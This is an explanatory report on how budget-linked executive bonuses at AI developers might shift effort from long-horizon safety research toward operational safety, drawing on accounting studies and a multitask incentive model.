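# Executive bonuses tied to safety budgets, and their effect on long-horizon safety research at AI developers

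## Budget-linked bonuses, safety budgets and the two kinds of safety work

Most large companies pay their senior managers a yearly bonus that usually depends on how the year's results compare with a target. When the target comes from the company's annual budget, the bonus is budget-linked. Researchers in accounting and economics have studied these bonuses for decades, and much of their evidence suggests that managers who receive them favour results that show within the year. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, could pay their executives for safety in the same way. Some safety work shows results within months, while other work may show none until the company is building much more capable systems. A yearly bonus might reward the two kinds very differently.

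An executive's pay normally has three parts: a fixed salary, an annual bonus and equity. The bonus is cash for one year's results, the shortest period used for any part of the package that depends on results. At senior levels it often roughly equals or exceeds the salary, according to Meridian Compensation Partners (2023), a consultancy that advises boards on pay. Equity means shares, or options to buy shares at a set price, that the company promises now and that become the executive's own later, when they vest. Some equity vests with time alone, and some also depends on performance, usually measured over three years. Fortune (2025) contrasts that norm with "moonshot" awards such as Tesla's 2018 grant to Elon Musk, which typically run for five, seven or ten years and pay out only if the company reaches very ambitious goals.

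### From budget to bonus target

*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen 2003) follows one company's budget round month by month. In mid-May the finance and strategy chiefs chose a profit target by working backwards from what Wall Street analysts expected. In June the heads of the business units sent in forecasts, low enough to be safe but not so low as to infuriate the chief executive. The forecasts never added up to the target, so bargaining over who would close the gap took up July, and the better negotiators had to close less of it. When the units presented their plans for the year in September, their strongest bargaining tool was an offer to defer or cancel "strategic" projects, whose costs come early and whose benefits may come much later. The board approved the budget in November, and bonuses then depended on whether the company hit the profit figure.

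The basic sequence is common, although Jensen was a fierce critic of the whole practice and one company's example can't show how widespread it is. Meridian Compensation Partners also says that target-setting typically begins with the operating plan or budget for the coming year, after which the board looks at past results, competitors, investors' expectations and long-term strategy. Accounting researchers study the bargaining under the term "budgetary slack", which is the room a manager builds into a budget by asking for an easy target or for more resources than the job needs.

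Once the board sets a target, a formula usually determines the bonus. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025), a survey of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500, found that 93% of them used measures and weights fixed in advance, up from 83% six years earlier. The median profit target was 6% above the previous year's actual profit.

### A worked bonus

An executive might have a target bonus of $1 million, which the company pays if the year goes exactly to plan. A typical formula for the bonus looks like this.

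| Result, as a percentage of target | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | Nothing |
| 80 to 100 | $500,000, plus $25,000 for each point above 80 |
| 100 to 120 | $1 million, plus $50,000 for each point above 100 |
| Above 120 | $2 million |

A result of 90 therefore pays $750,000 and a result of 110 pays $1.5 million. Small improvements below 80 or above 120 add nothing to the bonus, except that moving from 79 to 80 adds $500,000, as much as moving from 80 to 100.

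Jensen worried about those corners in the schedule. An executive who stands at 78 in November has good reason to find two more points, even by taking them from next year. At 60 the bonus is already lost, so the executive may as well move next year's costs into this year to improve next year's score. At 125 it makes sense to stop and put off anything that can wait. The slope can also make uneven performance pay more. Two years at exactly 100 pay $2 million in total, whereas a year at 80 followed by a year at 120 pays $2.5 million for the same combined performance.

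The table uses round numbers, but they are not unusual. SHRM, the professional body for human-resources managers, suggests a threshold at 80% or 90% of target and a maximum at 110% or 120% as a simple starting point, and says the most common payment at the threshold is half the target bonus. In FW Cook's newer figures, 36% of companies start the bonus from zero at the threshold, which removes the $500,000 jump, and 32% start it from half. The ranges are also narrower. For profit, the median plan starts paying at 10% below target and reaches its maximum at 9% above. If the formula in the table ran from 90 to 110 instead of from 80 to 120, each point would be worth twice as much, $50,000 below target and $100,000 above it. Executives under current plans may well feel more pressure over each point than the older descriptions imply.

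### What it could mean to pay for a safety budget

A safety budget sets out the money, staff and computing power that a developer assigns to safety for a period, and the results they are meant to deliver. A board could link executives' pay to the budget by rewarding them for spending it, staying within it, or meeting its safety targets. These three approaches are easy to confuse, but they give executives conflicting incentives.

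A bonus tied to safety spending rewards inputs. Public commitments on AI safety have often been expressed as inputs, so such a target would be easy to write into a bonus plan. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years, and that a group of scientists has called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Some of the accounting already exists. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

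A bonus for raising that share would at least not favor short-term work over long-term work, since an hour of computing spent on a ten-year problem counts as much as an hour spent on next month's release. But it would reward computing time whether or not the work achieved anything. Executives would also have some freedom over what to call safety because, as Gan notes, outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model does, so the share does not show the total effort.

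Bonuses for staying within budget are a normal way to control costs, but they are poorly suited to improving safety because they reward thrift. An executive can earn one by running the safety teams well, by requesting too much money at the start of the year, or by cancelling work that nobody will miss before December.

Pay for meeting safety targets rewards only the results that somebody specified in advance. Suppose the budget sets a target of 50 pre-release evaluations for the year and, for simplicity, that the whole bonus, $1 million for meeting the target, depends on them. Forty evaluations earn half of that amount. Each one from the 41st to the 50th adds $50,000, each one from the 51st to the 60th adds $100,000, and the 61st adds nothing. A discovery about how models reason internally that nobody can use for another four years also adds nothing unless the targets include it.

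No board would base the whole bonus on a count of evaluations. At the companies in FW Cook's survey that use formulas, the combined weight of non-financial measures averages 17%, though it is about 33% at energy companies and utilities. With a 17% weight, each evaluation between the 41st and the 50th would be worth $8,500 to the executive, a much weaker incentive for someone with a large salary and even more in equity.

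The question is mainly about bonuses for meeting safety targets, and "safety bonus" on its own refers to this kind. Of the three versions, these bonuses most closely resemble the budget-linked bonuses that researchers have studied elsewhere. They are also the most attractive at first glance, because they appear to reward safety itself rather than spending or restraint.

### Operational safety and long-horizon safety research

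Operational safety work makes current systems safer and shows results within about a year. Testing a model before release is the standard example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that developers commit to checking whether a model is approaching capabilities that could enable severe harm, securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft, and adding safeguards against misuse when they deploy it.

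Monitoring is another example, and it produces figures almost automatically. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. A separate system reviews what agents have already done, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. In incident response, a company can also time how long it takes to contain a problem, so a board has plenty of numbers to choose from. It is less clear whether these numbers are good measures of safety, because a fall in blocked actions could mean that the agents are behaving better or that the monitor is working less well.

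Long-horizon safety research is research whose value is uncertain and appears mainly in later, more capable systems. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to translate a model's weights into concepts that people can understand, so that they could eventually check what a system believes and how it reasons. Safety by design is the search for new kinds of AI system that are safe by construction, for instance because a formal proof shows that they will behave in certain ways. In debate, two copies of an AI system criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. Researchers hope this will let the judge supervise work too difficult to assess unaided.

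Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Interpretability accounted for 24% of them, safety evaluations for 11% and safety by design for 3%. So developers published a good deal of work with a distant payoff in that period, though the count leaves out unpublished work, and a company may have less reason to write papers about its release tests. The researchers also asked what a company gains from each line of research. They judged debate too early in its development to help with current systems, which limited its value to a company's reputation, and they did not expect the incentive to work on safety by design to grow much.

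Slow results do not make long-horizon safety research less valuable. In Gan's model of how a developer should divide its computing power, safety knowledge accumulates and lowers every later risk, so knowledge gained earlier protects more of what follows. The model is stylised, and Gan takes its risk figures from a scenario rather than estimating them. Still, it shows why the date when research produces results is a poor guide to when a company should start it.

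The two kinds of safety work differ in time horizon rather than subject matter. Delaney and colleagues put debate in the same category as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed that method for safety, but it also made chatbots more useful, which gave companies an immediate commercial reason to adopt it that they did not have for debate.

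A single project can also start as long-horizon research and become operational safety work. For example, a team might spend two years trying to detect deception from a model's internal activity without knowing whether the signal it is looking for exists. If the method works well enough in the third year for the release team to run it on every new model, it becomes another release check with a pass rate and a completion date. A bonus for completed release checks would reward the executive in year three, but would have given them no reason to protect the project in the first two years.

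Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish how they use their computing power, which could make part of this boundary visible. Their example lists classifiers that monitor for misuse separately from research that does little to make models more capable, each with 4% of the total. The hypothetical deception detector would presumably start in the research line and move to the classifier line once it was in use as a monitor. These categories don't match the boundary exactly, because Dean and Larsen count evaluations as part of the company's internal use of its models and class any work that improves both safety and capability as capability work. That second rule could classify a fair amount of what researchers regard as long-horizon safety as capability work.

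Existing pay plans provide little evidence. The consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed 2,500 companies' disclosures and found only 65 that included AI in executive incentives. Such goals mostly concern the adoption of AI, not the safety of the models a company builds. According to a managing director at FW Cook quoted in Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, they have so far appeared mainly in annual bonuses, not long-term incentives.

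No known study has directly tested whether annual bonuses for meeting safety-budget targets lead executives at an AI developer to favour operational safety at the expense of long-horizon safety research. Any answer has to be inferred from other companies and from economic theory.

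## Evidence that budget-linked bonuses make managers favour the short term

Accounting textbooks commonly teach that annual targets make managers short-sighted. One, by Kenneth Merchant and Wim Van der Stede, calls an excessive focus on short-term performance "an almost inevitable side-effect" of controlling managers through accounting results (quoted in Marginson, McAulay and colleagues, 2009, *Performance Measures and Short-Termism*). Merchant and Van der Stede had each surveyed managers on this point years earlier, and neither had found a strong direct link.

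Short-termism is hard to measure because it means choosing a smaller early gain over a larger later one, so researchers have to know what the manager gave up. Most studies use easier measures, such as how managers say they divide their time or how much their company spends on research. Few separate the effect of the bonus from the effects of everything else that depends on the budget. Under tight budget control, as Van der Stede describes it, a manager who misses the target may face intervention from senior management and lose resources, the bonus and ultimately the job.

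### Tight budgets and lost slack

For *The effects of financial controls on data manipulation and management Myopia*, Merchant (1990) interviewed and surveyed managers of profit centres, the units responsible for their own revenue and costs, at one large American firm. Merchant measured the managers' outlook by the share of their time they spent on matters affecting profit within a given period. A second measure was how much financial controls discouraged new ideas, judged by the controls' effect on discretionary spending.

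Managers who felt more pressure from financial controls reported more discouragement of new ideas, and this correlation was clear. They also tended to spend less of their time on the long term, but Merchant described that correlation as "barely statistically significant". Marginson (2009) emphasises this phrase in *Accounting Controls Cause Short-Termism*, a sceptical review of the literature.

Neither measure quite captures short-termism. Time use shows where a manager's attention goes, but a manager whose unit is losing money may be right to focus on the current quarter. The measure of discouraged ideas is more relevant to safety research, because a research project is a new idea that costs money before it produces anything. But controls that discourage ideas presumably discourage some bad ones too. Marginson points out that a manager's answer about reduced spending doesn't show whether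 the manager was giving up long-term benefits for short-term results.

Van der Stede (2000) surveyed 153 general managers of business units for *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*. The survey found no direct link between rigid budgets and short-term thinking, but it did find an indirect one through budgetary slack. Managers under rigid budgets built less slack into them, and managers with less slack concentrated more on matters that affect short-term results. Marginson quotes the paper as stating that the style of budgetary control "does not directly affect" managers' time orientation. Later writers have cited the paper both for and against the claim that budgets cause short-termism, probably because it contains a null result and an indirect effect.

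Suppose a unit can realistically earn $10 million in a year, but its manager has persuaded headquarters to set a target of $9 million. The manager can spend $1 million on trials that won't pay off for years and still earn the full bonus. If headquarters sees through the request and sets the target at $10 million, every dollar spent on the trials puts the bonus at risk. Removing the slack from the target could therefore discourage the manager from funding the trials.

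The effect looks small. Taylor's (2004) summary of the paper, which places the survey in Belgium, reports that the statistical model explained about 25% of the variation in slack but under 7% of the variation in time orientation. In a survey of Dutch financial managers, Van Rinsum (2006), in *Performance Measurement and Managerial Time Orientation*, again found that managers with more slack spent more of their time on long-term work, but the correlation was only 0.16 and fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

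It is also uncertain whether tighter budgets caused managers to favour the short term. More profitable units in Van der Stede's survey had looser budgets, and a profitable unit may be able to plan further ahead however tight its budget. The model controlled for past performance, but managers answered the survey only once, so the data cannot show that they lost budget slack before their outlook changed.

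Some budget slack is waste, but some pays for experiments, and companies seem to know this. Van der Stede (2001), in *The effect of corporate diversification and business unit strategy*, found that units competing through distinctive products had looser budgets, which gave them the slack their strategies needed. Similarly, if a safety team's budget includes more staff than the promised evaluations require, the spare time may support research outside the team's targets. A bonus for running the budget tightly would tend to remove that time.

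A budget's effect on managers also depends on how often it is hard to meet. In *The achievability of budget targets in profit centers*, Merchant and Manzoni studied 54 profit centres in 12 corporations and found that managers could expect to reach most budget targets in eight or nine years out of ten, whereas most textbooks recommended targets that managers would reach less than half the time. Managers with such achievable targets would seldom need to sacrifice future results to meet them. The pressure that Van der Stede describes should therefore appear mainly in bad years, or at companies with unusually demanding budgets.

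National culture may change the effect too, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one company per country, and later events at the Japanese company cast doubt on it. *The Use of Organizational Controls and Their Effects on Data Manipulation* (Chow, Kato and Merchant, 1993) extended Merchant's work to Japan. The Japanese company was Toshiba, according to Doan (2003), which summarises the published version. At equal tightness of control, Toshiba's managers showed less manipulation of figures and less discouragement of new ideas than managers at an American firm, as the researchers had predicted from Japan's less individualist culture. In 2015 Toshiba's chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that the company had inflated its profits. Van der Stede cites press reports that blamed a culture, spanning three generations of chief executives, of pressing employees to meet aggressive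 short-term profit targets.

### Gaming, ratchets and Jensen's straight line

The evidence differs for the two halves of Jensen's argument, dishonest bargaining over the target and distorted decisions to reach it.

Walker and Johnson (1999) studied target-setting at a Fortune 250 consumer-products company that introduced budget-based bonuses for its sales staff. According to Martinez's (2002) summary, they had ten years of data, with actual quarterly sales and two sets of estimates. They predicted that staff would submit lower, easier estimates once their pay depended on them. The design has an advantage over a survey because it compares a company with itself instead of with companies that chose other plans. But even a large drop in the estimates would be evidence of slack and would not show that anyone neglected long-term work. If Van der Stede is right, the slack might even protect such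 work, so the lying that Jensen deplored could partly offset the short-termism.

The strongest studies of the second half of Jensen's argument concern the timing of profits. Healy (1985), whose work Van Rinsum reviews, obtained the bonus contracts of executives at 94 companies. Executives raised reported profit when this would increase their bonus, and deferred profit to later years when the bonus had reached its maximum or was out of reach. Holthausen and colleagues (1995) confirmed that executives deferred profit when the bonus had reached its maximum, but not when it was out of reach. They also found that bonus plans had no significant effect on research and development spending. Van Rinsum judges the evidence on reporting to be quite strong and the evidence on investment "weak at best".

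An executive might readily move a sale from January to December to earn a bonus but still refuse to close a safety research team, which would do more harm and be harder to reverse.

Under target ratcheting, a company raises a target after a good year but does not lower it by as much after a bad one. A manager who expects this has a reason to hold back. If a unit could earn $12 million against a target of $10 million, the manager may prefer to report $10.5 million and avoid a target of $12 million next year.

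An LSE article by Van der Stede describes a survey of pay practices at 666 entities, which found that the ratchet applied mainly to weaker managers. Companies raised these managers' profit targets when they met or beat them, and rarely lowered the targets after a miss. For managers with a good record, companies commonly lowered the target after a miss. Good managers therefore had less to fear from an exceptional year or a poor one. The survey suggests that boards consider more than one year when they set annual targets, even though the bonus covers only one.

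Ratcheting can also discourage short-termism. Leone and Rock (2002), also in Van Rinsum's review, studied the business units of a large multinational. They found that managers avoided accounting choices that produced only a one-off gain, since it would raise later targets that they could not keep meeting. Choices that led to lasting improvement remained worthwhile. This reasoning applies if the manager expects to stay for at least five years. Someone who plans to leave sooner can take the one-off gain and leave the higher target to a successor.

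Jensen proposed cutting the link between budgets and bonuses. In *Corporate Budgeting Is Broken — Let's Fix It*, his 2001 Harvard Business Review article, he wrote that the usual practice "encourages managers to lie and cheat", as quoted in CFO. Companies would keep budgets for planning, but bonuses would rise in a straight line with what managers achieve, regardless of what they had said they could achieve. Lamb (2003), a summary of the article, lists some conditions. Promotions must not depend on the budget either, or the same incentive returns. A company that uses several measures has to combine them into one clear measure of overall performance, and it should avoid ratios such as return on sales, which encourage gaming. It also needs good controls, because a dishonest manager can inflate results under any plan.

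If the bonus is 1% of a unit's profit, a manager earns $2 million in total from a year at $80 million followed by a year at $120 million, the same as from two years at $100 million. The manager therefore gains nothing by moving profit from one year to the other. Under the earlier schedule with a threshold and a cap, the uneven years paid $500,000 more than the even ones.

Jensen's linear bonus does less to protect work with a distant payoff. Cancelling a $5 million research project raises this year's profit by $5 million and the bonus by $50,000. If the project would have earned $20 million in its eighth year, cancelling it costs the manager $200,000 that year, but only if the manager is still there and on the same plan. The proposal removes the incentive to shift profit between adjacent years or lie about the budget, but a manager who expects to move on in three years still has much the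 same reason to cancel the project.

### Cuts to research and development

Research and development spending is the nearest corporate equivalent to long-horizon safety research. It is also convenient to study, because companies report it and American accounting rules generally require them to deduct it from profit in the year they incur it. Cutting it therefore raises that year's profit.

Hoskisson and colleagues (1993) come closest to testing how annual bonuses affect research spending. According to Van Rinsum, they surveyed chief executives and found that companies that based divisional managers' incentives on annual financial results spent less on research and development. The incentives may have led managers to favour the short term, but it may also be that companies with little to gain from research see no harm in paying for annual results. A survey of this kind can't be used to distinguish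 between the two explanations.

The best-known figures come from Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), who asked 401 financial executives what they would do to reach an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the company's value. The executives had no obvious reason to exaggerate their short-termism.

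But a budget is an internal plan, while an earnings target is usually the profit per share that analysts expect, or last year's figure, and missing it can hurt the share price. The two can be closely connected, as they were at the company in Jensen's account. Still, the executives whom Graham and colleagues surveyed rated share prices and their own reputations as more important reasons for meeting earnings targets than bonuses. The survey shows that senior executives will sacrifice long-term spending to meet a yearly or quarterly number, but it gives much less reason to think that bonuses make them do it.

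Executives may also misjudge what investors want. Marginson reviews several studies and reports that share prices tended to rise around announcements of research and development projects. Investors as a group seemed willing to pay for long-term projects, even if managers felt pressure to neglect them.

A chief executive two years from retirement will collect bonuses on this year's profit but not on the products that today's research makes possible. Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives of companies with substantial research programmes spent less on research and development in their final years. The cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more of the company's shares. Other researchers have looked for a similar pattern around the dates when executives' shares vest.

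Cheng (2004) found no such drop in research spending as chief executives approached retirement, and found that their pay became more closely tied to that spending. This summary relies on Van Rinsum's account of an earlier version of the paper. Cheng's interpretation is that boards anticipated the problem and adjusted pay to prevent it. The two results are compatible if boards had learned to protect research by the period Cheng studied, or if Cheng's companies had more attentive boards.

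Either way, Cheng's finding is the most encouraging in this literature for anyone designing a safety bonus, because it suggests that a board can counteract short-termism when it knows what to monitor. Those boards had an easier task, though, because research and development spending appears in the accounts as a single figure. Boards of AI developers would first have to decide what counts as long-horizon safety research.

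### Studies that found little or no effect

Marginson's review concludes that the link between accounting controls and short-termism seems "more conceptual fiction than empirical fact". Marginson accepts only Merchant's weak correlation as evidence for the link. Marginson and McAulay (2008) used a more direct measure of short-termism than time use, asking managers how far they were prepared to sacrifice long-term benefits to meet short-term targets. Managers whose superiors relied heavily on accounting figures were no more willing to do this. Uncertainty about what the job required and the influence of other people at work did seem to matter.

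Some studies in the review found the opposite. Abernethy and colleagues (2007) found that senior management used accounting returns to shift business-unit managers' attention towards long-term activities. Otley's (1978) findings were in between. Managers whose superiors weighed efficiency as well as the budget spent 12% of their time on long-term planning, compared with 7.5% for others.

Marginson argues persuasively that little evidence supported a confident orthodoxy, but the review covers accounting controls and sets aside the pay that companies attach to them. Marginson lists pay systems among the alternative explanations that researchers should examine, so the review's conclusions are consistent with bonuses causing short-termism.

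The study by Marginson and colleagues is more relevant to safety targets because it also covers non-financial measures such as quality and customer satisfaction. The researchers surveyed senior managers at a large telecommunications company and distinguished two ways of using a measure. In diagnostic use, superiors compare results with a preset standard and step in when someone falls short. In interactive use, they discuss the figures face to face with subordinates, question the assumptions behind them and look for new ideas.

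Neither diagnostic nor interactive use of financial measures had a detectable link with short-termism. For non-financial measures, managers who faced more diagnostic use were more likely to put the short term ahead of the long term, while those who experienced more interactive use were less likely to. This complicates the usual remedy for short-sighted financial targets, which is to add non-financial ones. A bonus for completing 50 evaluations, for example, would be a highly diagnostic use of a non-financial measure.

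Marginson and colleagues studied only one company, however, and an earlier study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Van Rinsum, Moers (2001) found no effect from merely evaluating managers on financial or non-financial measures. When superiors set targets on those measures, financial targets were associated with a shorter outlook and non-financial targets with a longer one. Moers measured how managers spent their time, while Marginson and colleagues measured their willingness to sacrifice the future, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies suggest that the way superiors use a measure matters, but they conflict on whether non-financial targets help or harm, which is what a board considering safety targets would most like to know.

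Van Rinsum's own work combined a survey with an experiment. The survey covered 151 financial managers in the Netherlands, and the typical respondent spent 20% of working time on matters that would affect profit only after more than a year. How often managers were assessed on accounting results had no clear effect of its own on that share. Of the managers who reported how often they were assessed, about three-quarters were on a monthly cycle and none was on a cycle longer than a year. The result is therefore weak evidence that annual bonuses are harmless, because the survey allowed a comparison of annual assessment with monthly assessment but not with anything longer.

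Managers whose superiors relied more on personal judgement, and less on fixed criteria, spent somewhat more time on the long term. That result weakened when Van Rinsum refined the measures.

In the experiment, 188 students each decided how much to invest on behalf of a company over 16 periods. An investment raised profit only after six periods, so investments in the last six periods could not increase the student's own reward. Some students received a profit-based bonus every eight periods, and the others received bonuses more frequently. In the last six periods, students with the eight-period bonus invested about 25,500 on average, nearly twice the 13,500 that the others invested. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they had considered what would happen to the company after the task.

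This is some of the best causal evidence available, because Van Rinsum assigned the students to the different cycles rather than letting them choose. In the first ten periods, when investing could still pay the students themselves, the cycle made little consistent difference. Frequent scoring made students less willing to invest for the benefit of a company they were about to leave, but it did not make them ignore their own future rewards. An executive whose research programme will produce results under a successor may well be in a similar position, although students in a laboratory had no careers or colleagues to consider.

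### How much weight the findings can bear

Companies choose their pay plans for reasons that also affect how managers think. HassabElnaby and colleagues (2005, cited in Van Rinsum) found that companies in financial distress tended to drop non-financial measures from their pay contracts, while those with long product cycles were more likely to keep them. A distressed company will therefore tend to have both a bonus that depends on annual profit and managers who worry about this year, even if the bonus doesn't influence them. Few of the field studies can rule out this explanation. A convincing test would need companies to change their bonuses for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

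A short-term focus can also be right, as when a distressed company needs cash soon to survive. Van der Stede makes the same point about research cuts, which are short-sighted only when they raise this year's earnings at the expense of lasting value. Cancelling a hopeless project improves both earnings and lasting value, so a study that counts every fall in research spending as short-termism will overstate the problem. Such a study can also understate it, by missing managers who keep the research budget intact but spend it on quick, safe projects.

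The studies give good reason to expect that managers whose bonuses depend on an annual target will bargain for an easier target and shift profits between years. Some will probably also cut long-term work when they might miss the target, particularly if they expect to leave before it produces results. The evidence does not support the textbook claim that short-termism is almost inevitable. The null results also do not show that bonuses are harmless, because most come from studies that examined how superiors use accounting figures and did not vary anyone's pay.

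Most of the survey evidence also comes from people who run business units or manage their finances, whereas a safety bonus at an AI developer would go to the most senior executives. About 17% of the pay of the managers in Van Rinsum's study was variable, and almost none of it was in shares. Senior executives usually have much more at stake in the annual bonus, but they also tend to hold equity that could lose value if they neglect the company's future. They could therefore favour the current year more or less strongly than the managers in these studies did.

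## How a safety bonus moves effort between products, operational safety and research

Executives who care about the company's position in ten years as much as about the next quarter may still neglect long-horizon safety research if their bonus rewards other work. Their time is limited, and time spent on that research takes away from the work that earns the bonus. Economists call this the multitask problem. When an employer measures and pays for only some of a person's tasks, the person shifts effort toward them.

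The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover. Both predictions can be right, because pay affects how hard people work and what they work on.

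In the model, the employer can't observe effort. It has a measure for each task that equals the employee's effort plus random error, and it pays a salary plus a fixed rate for each point on each measure. The employee does more of a task until the pay for a little more work only just makes up for the added burden. That burden depends on how much the employee is doing on other tasks. Two tasks are substitutes if work on one makes the other harder to fit in, and complements if it makes the other easier.

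### A three-task example

Suppose an executive divides effort between products (task 1), operational safety (task 2) and long-horizon safety research (task 3). The efforts are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and their personal cost to the executive is

½(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃²) + *g*(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃ + *a*₂*a*₃)

Because the effort terms are squared, each extra unit of effort on a task is harder to supply than the one before. The number *g* sets how strongly the tasks compete. When *g* is zero they don't compete, and as *g* approaches 1, an hour on one task becomes a perfect substitute for an hour on another.

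Each task also has a reward per unit of effort, *b*₁, *b*₂ or *b*₃, which combines pay with personal motives such as curiosity or a belief that the work matters. The executive stops adding effort to a task when its marginal cost, *a*ᵢ plus *g* times the effort on the other two tasks, reaches *b*ᵢ. Solving the three equations together gives

*a*ᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *gS*)/(1 − *g*), where *S* = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃)/(1 + 2*g*)

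*S* equals the executive's total effort. A higher reward for any one task raises *S*, which reduces effort on the other two through the term *gS*. The formula applies as long as all three efforts are positive.

The table shows what happens when *g* is 0.2 and the board doubles the reward for operational safety. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities at an AI developer.

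| | Products | Operational safety | Long-horizon research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at first | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effort at first | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Reward after the change | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Effort after the change | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Research and products each lose 0.07 in effort. This is 40% of the research effort but only 8% of the product effort, because research started much smaller.

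The bonus still looks good by some standards. Effort on operational safety rises by 0.43, and about two-thirds of that comes from the executive working harder overall. Total effort on the two kinds of safety work rises from 0.36 to 0.71. Research falls by a sixth of a unit for each unit of operational effort gained. Leaving products aside, the bonus therefore makes safety worse only if a little more research improves safety over six times as much as a little more operational work. Somebody who thinks today's tests will be of little use for judging much more capable systems might well believe that. Research could also become more valuable relative to operational work as it shrinks, because the last projects to be cut are presumably the best ones. In this example, research stops when the operational reward reaches 1.4.

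The size of the loss depends heavily on *g*. In the next table, the rewards start at the same values and the operational reward again doubles, but the competition between tasks varies from row to row.

| *g* | Research at first | Research after the change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.94 | +13% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −13% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | −40% |
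| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0 | −100% |

A modest change in an unmeasured number can therefore determine whether the bonus slightly reduces research or ends it. If *g* is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and a bonus for operational safety increases research. This could happen if release tests kept revealing strange behaviour and this made it easier for the executive to get researchers to investigate it.

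In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best rates of pay depend on whether doing one task makes another easier or harder for the employee, not on whether the tasks are more valuable to the employer in combination. Good research may make every later test more informative, but a bonus for testing gives the executive no reason to do more research unless running tests also makes research easier to carry out.

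### Budgets, rules and separate jobs

In the example, the executive can increase safety effort by working harder or by taking time from products. A fixed safety budget removes both options. If the board holds combined safety effort at its original 0.36, any effort added to operational safety has to come from research. At the doubled reward, the executive would like operational effort to exceed research effort by 0.5, which is more than the entire budget, so research falls to zero while product effort stays at 0.93.

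A board can protect safety work as a whole from the product teams by fixing the safety budget. But if executives also get a bonus for operational safety, any extra resources for that work must come from research.

A ring-fenced research budget, which managers may not spend on anything else during the period, has the opposite effect. With research held at 0.18, doubling the operational reward raises operational effort to 0.60 instead of 0.61 and lowers product effort to 0.85 instead of 0.86. In this example, protecting research therefore reduces each of the other two efforts by only 0.01.

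Holmström and Milgrom give a more general reason to use such rules. They consider an employer who can forbid an outside activity but can't easily limit it by monitoring, such as personal telephone calls at work. The harder it is to measure an employee's main work, the weaker the incentive pay should be, and the more outside activities the employer should forbid. Some bureaucratic rules that seem to obstruct good work may therefore be substitutes for incentive pay that would distort it. A ring-fence is a similar rule, though it protects only money, staff and computing power. An executive can comply with it while assigning the best researchers to the next release or ignoring what the research team finds.

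Another option is to divide the work between people. Holmström and Milgrom show that an employer with two identical employees should still give them different jobs, one with tasks that are easy to measure and the other with tasks that are hard to measure. The employer can then attach strong incentives to the first job without drawing effort away from the second. For a developer, this could mean having a head of research whose pay does not depend on release tests.

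They acknowledge that their model assumes the employer can group tasks however it likes, whereas a factory worker who produces quickly can't leave the product's quality to somebody else. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, finds that joint accountability can work better than individual accountability when multitask problems are severe, and that sharing poorly measured tasks among several people sometimes helps. Even with separate jobs, a chief executive with a bonus for operational safety still decides which team gets new engineers, so separation makes the bonus less likely to draw effort away from research but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

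### Evidence that effort moves

American nursing homes are a useful test because the competing tasks there were all aspects of quality. In 2002 the federal agency that certifies the homes began publishing some of the quality measures its inspectors tracked. Homes then improved on the published measures but became significantly worse on the unpublished ones, according to *Multitasking at work* (Bartel, 2017), a review of research on the problem. The incentive was publicity rather than a bonus, and the data could not show whether residents were worse off overall. But the result suggests that rewarding one part of quality can harm another, which is the concern about safety bonuses.

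The closest evidence on innovation comes from a Chinese packaging manufacturer. *Incentive Contracts and Extra-Role Behaviors* (Cai, Gallani and Shin, 2019) followed 513 employees there from 2014 to 2016, who received fixed pay, pay based entirely on output, or a mixture. The company invited everyone to suggest improvements and paid 1% to 3% of a month's wages for each idea it approved. The odds that an employee made a suggestion in a given month were about 59% lower on output-based pay than on fixed pay, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

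The effect of output-based pay also depended on the kind of idea. Employees on output-based pay were about as likely as others to suggest improvements to their own task, which could increase their earnings. They proposed fewer ideas that would help other departments or reduce general costs, a pattern Cai and colleagues also emphasise in *Pay for Performance and Innovative Thinking*, their later summary in Strategic Finance. The researchers could not estimate the effect on ideas with long-term benefits, apparently because nobody on output-based pay had submitted one.

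The company gave more output-based contracts to people it hired in busy months, which makes it less likely that creative people had simply chosen fixed pay. But these were mostly front-line workers for whom innovation was optional. Long-horizon safety research is part of an AI developer's stated work, and the developer's executives may feel more responsible for it than a machine operator feels for another department's costs.

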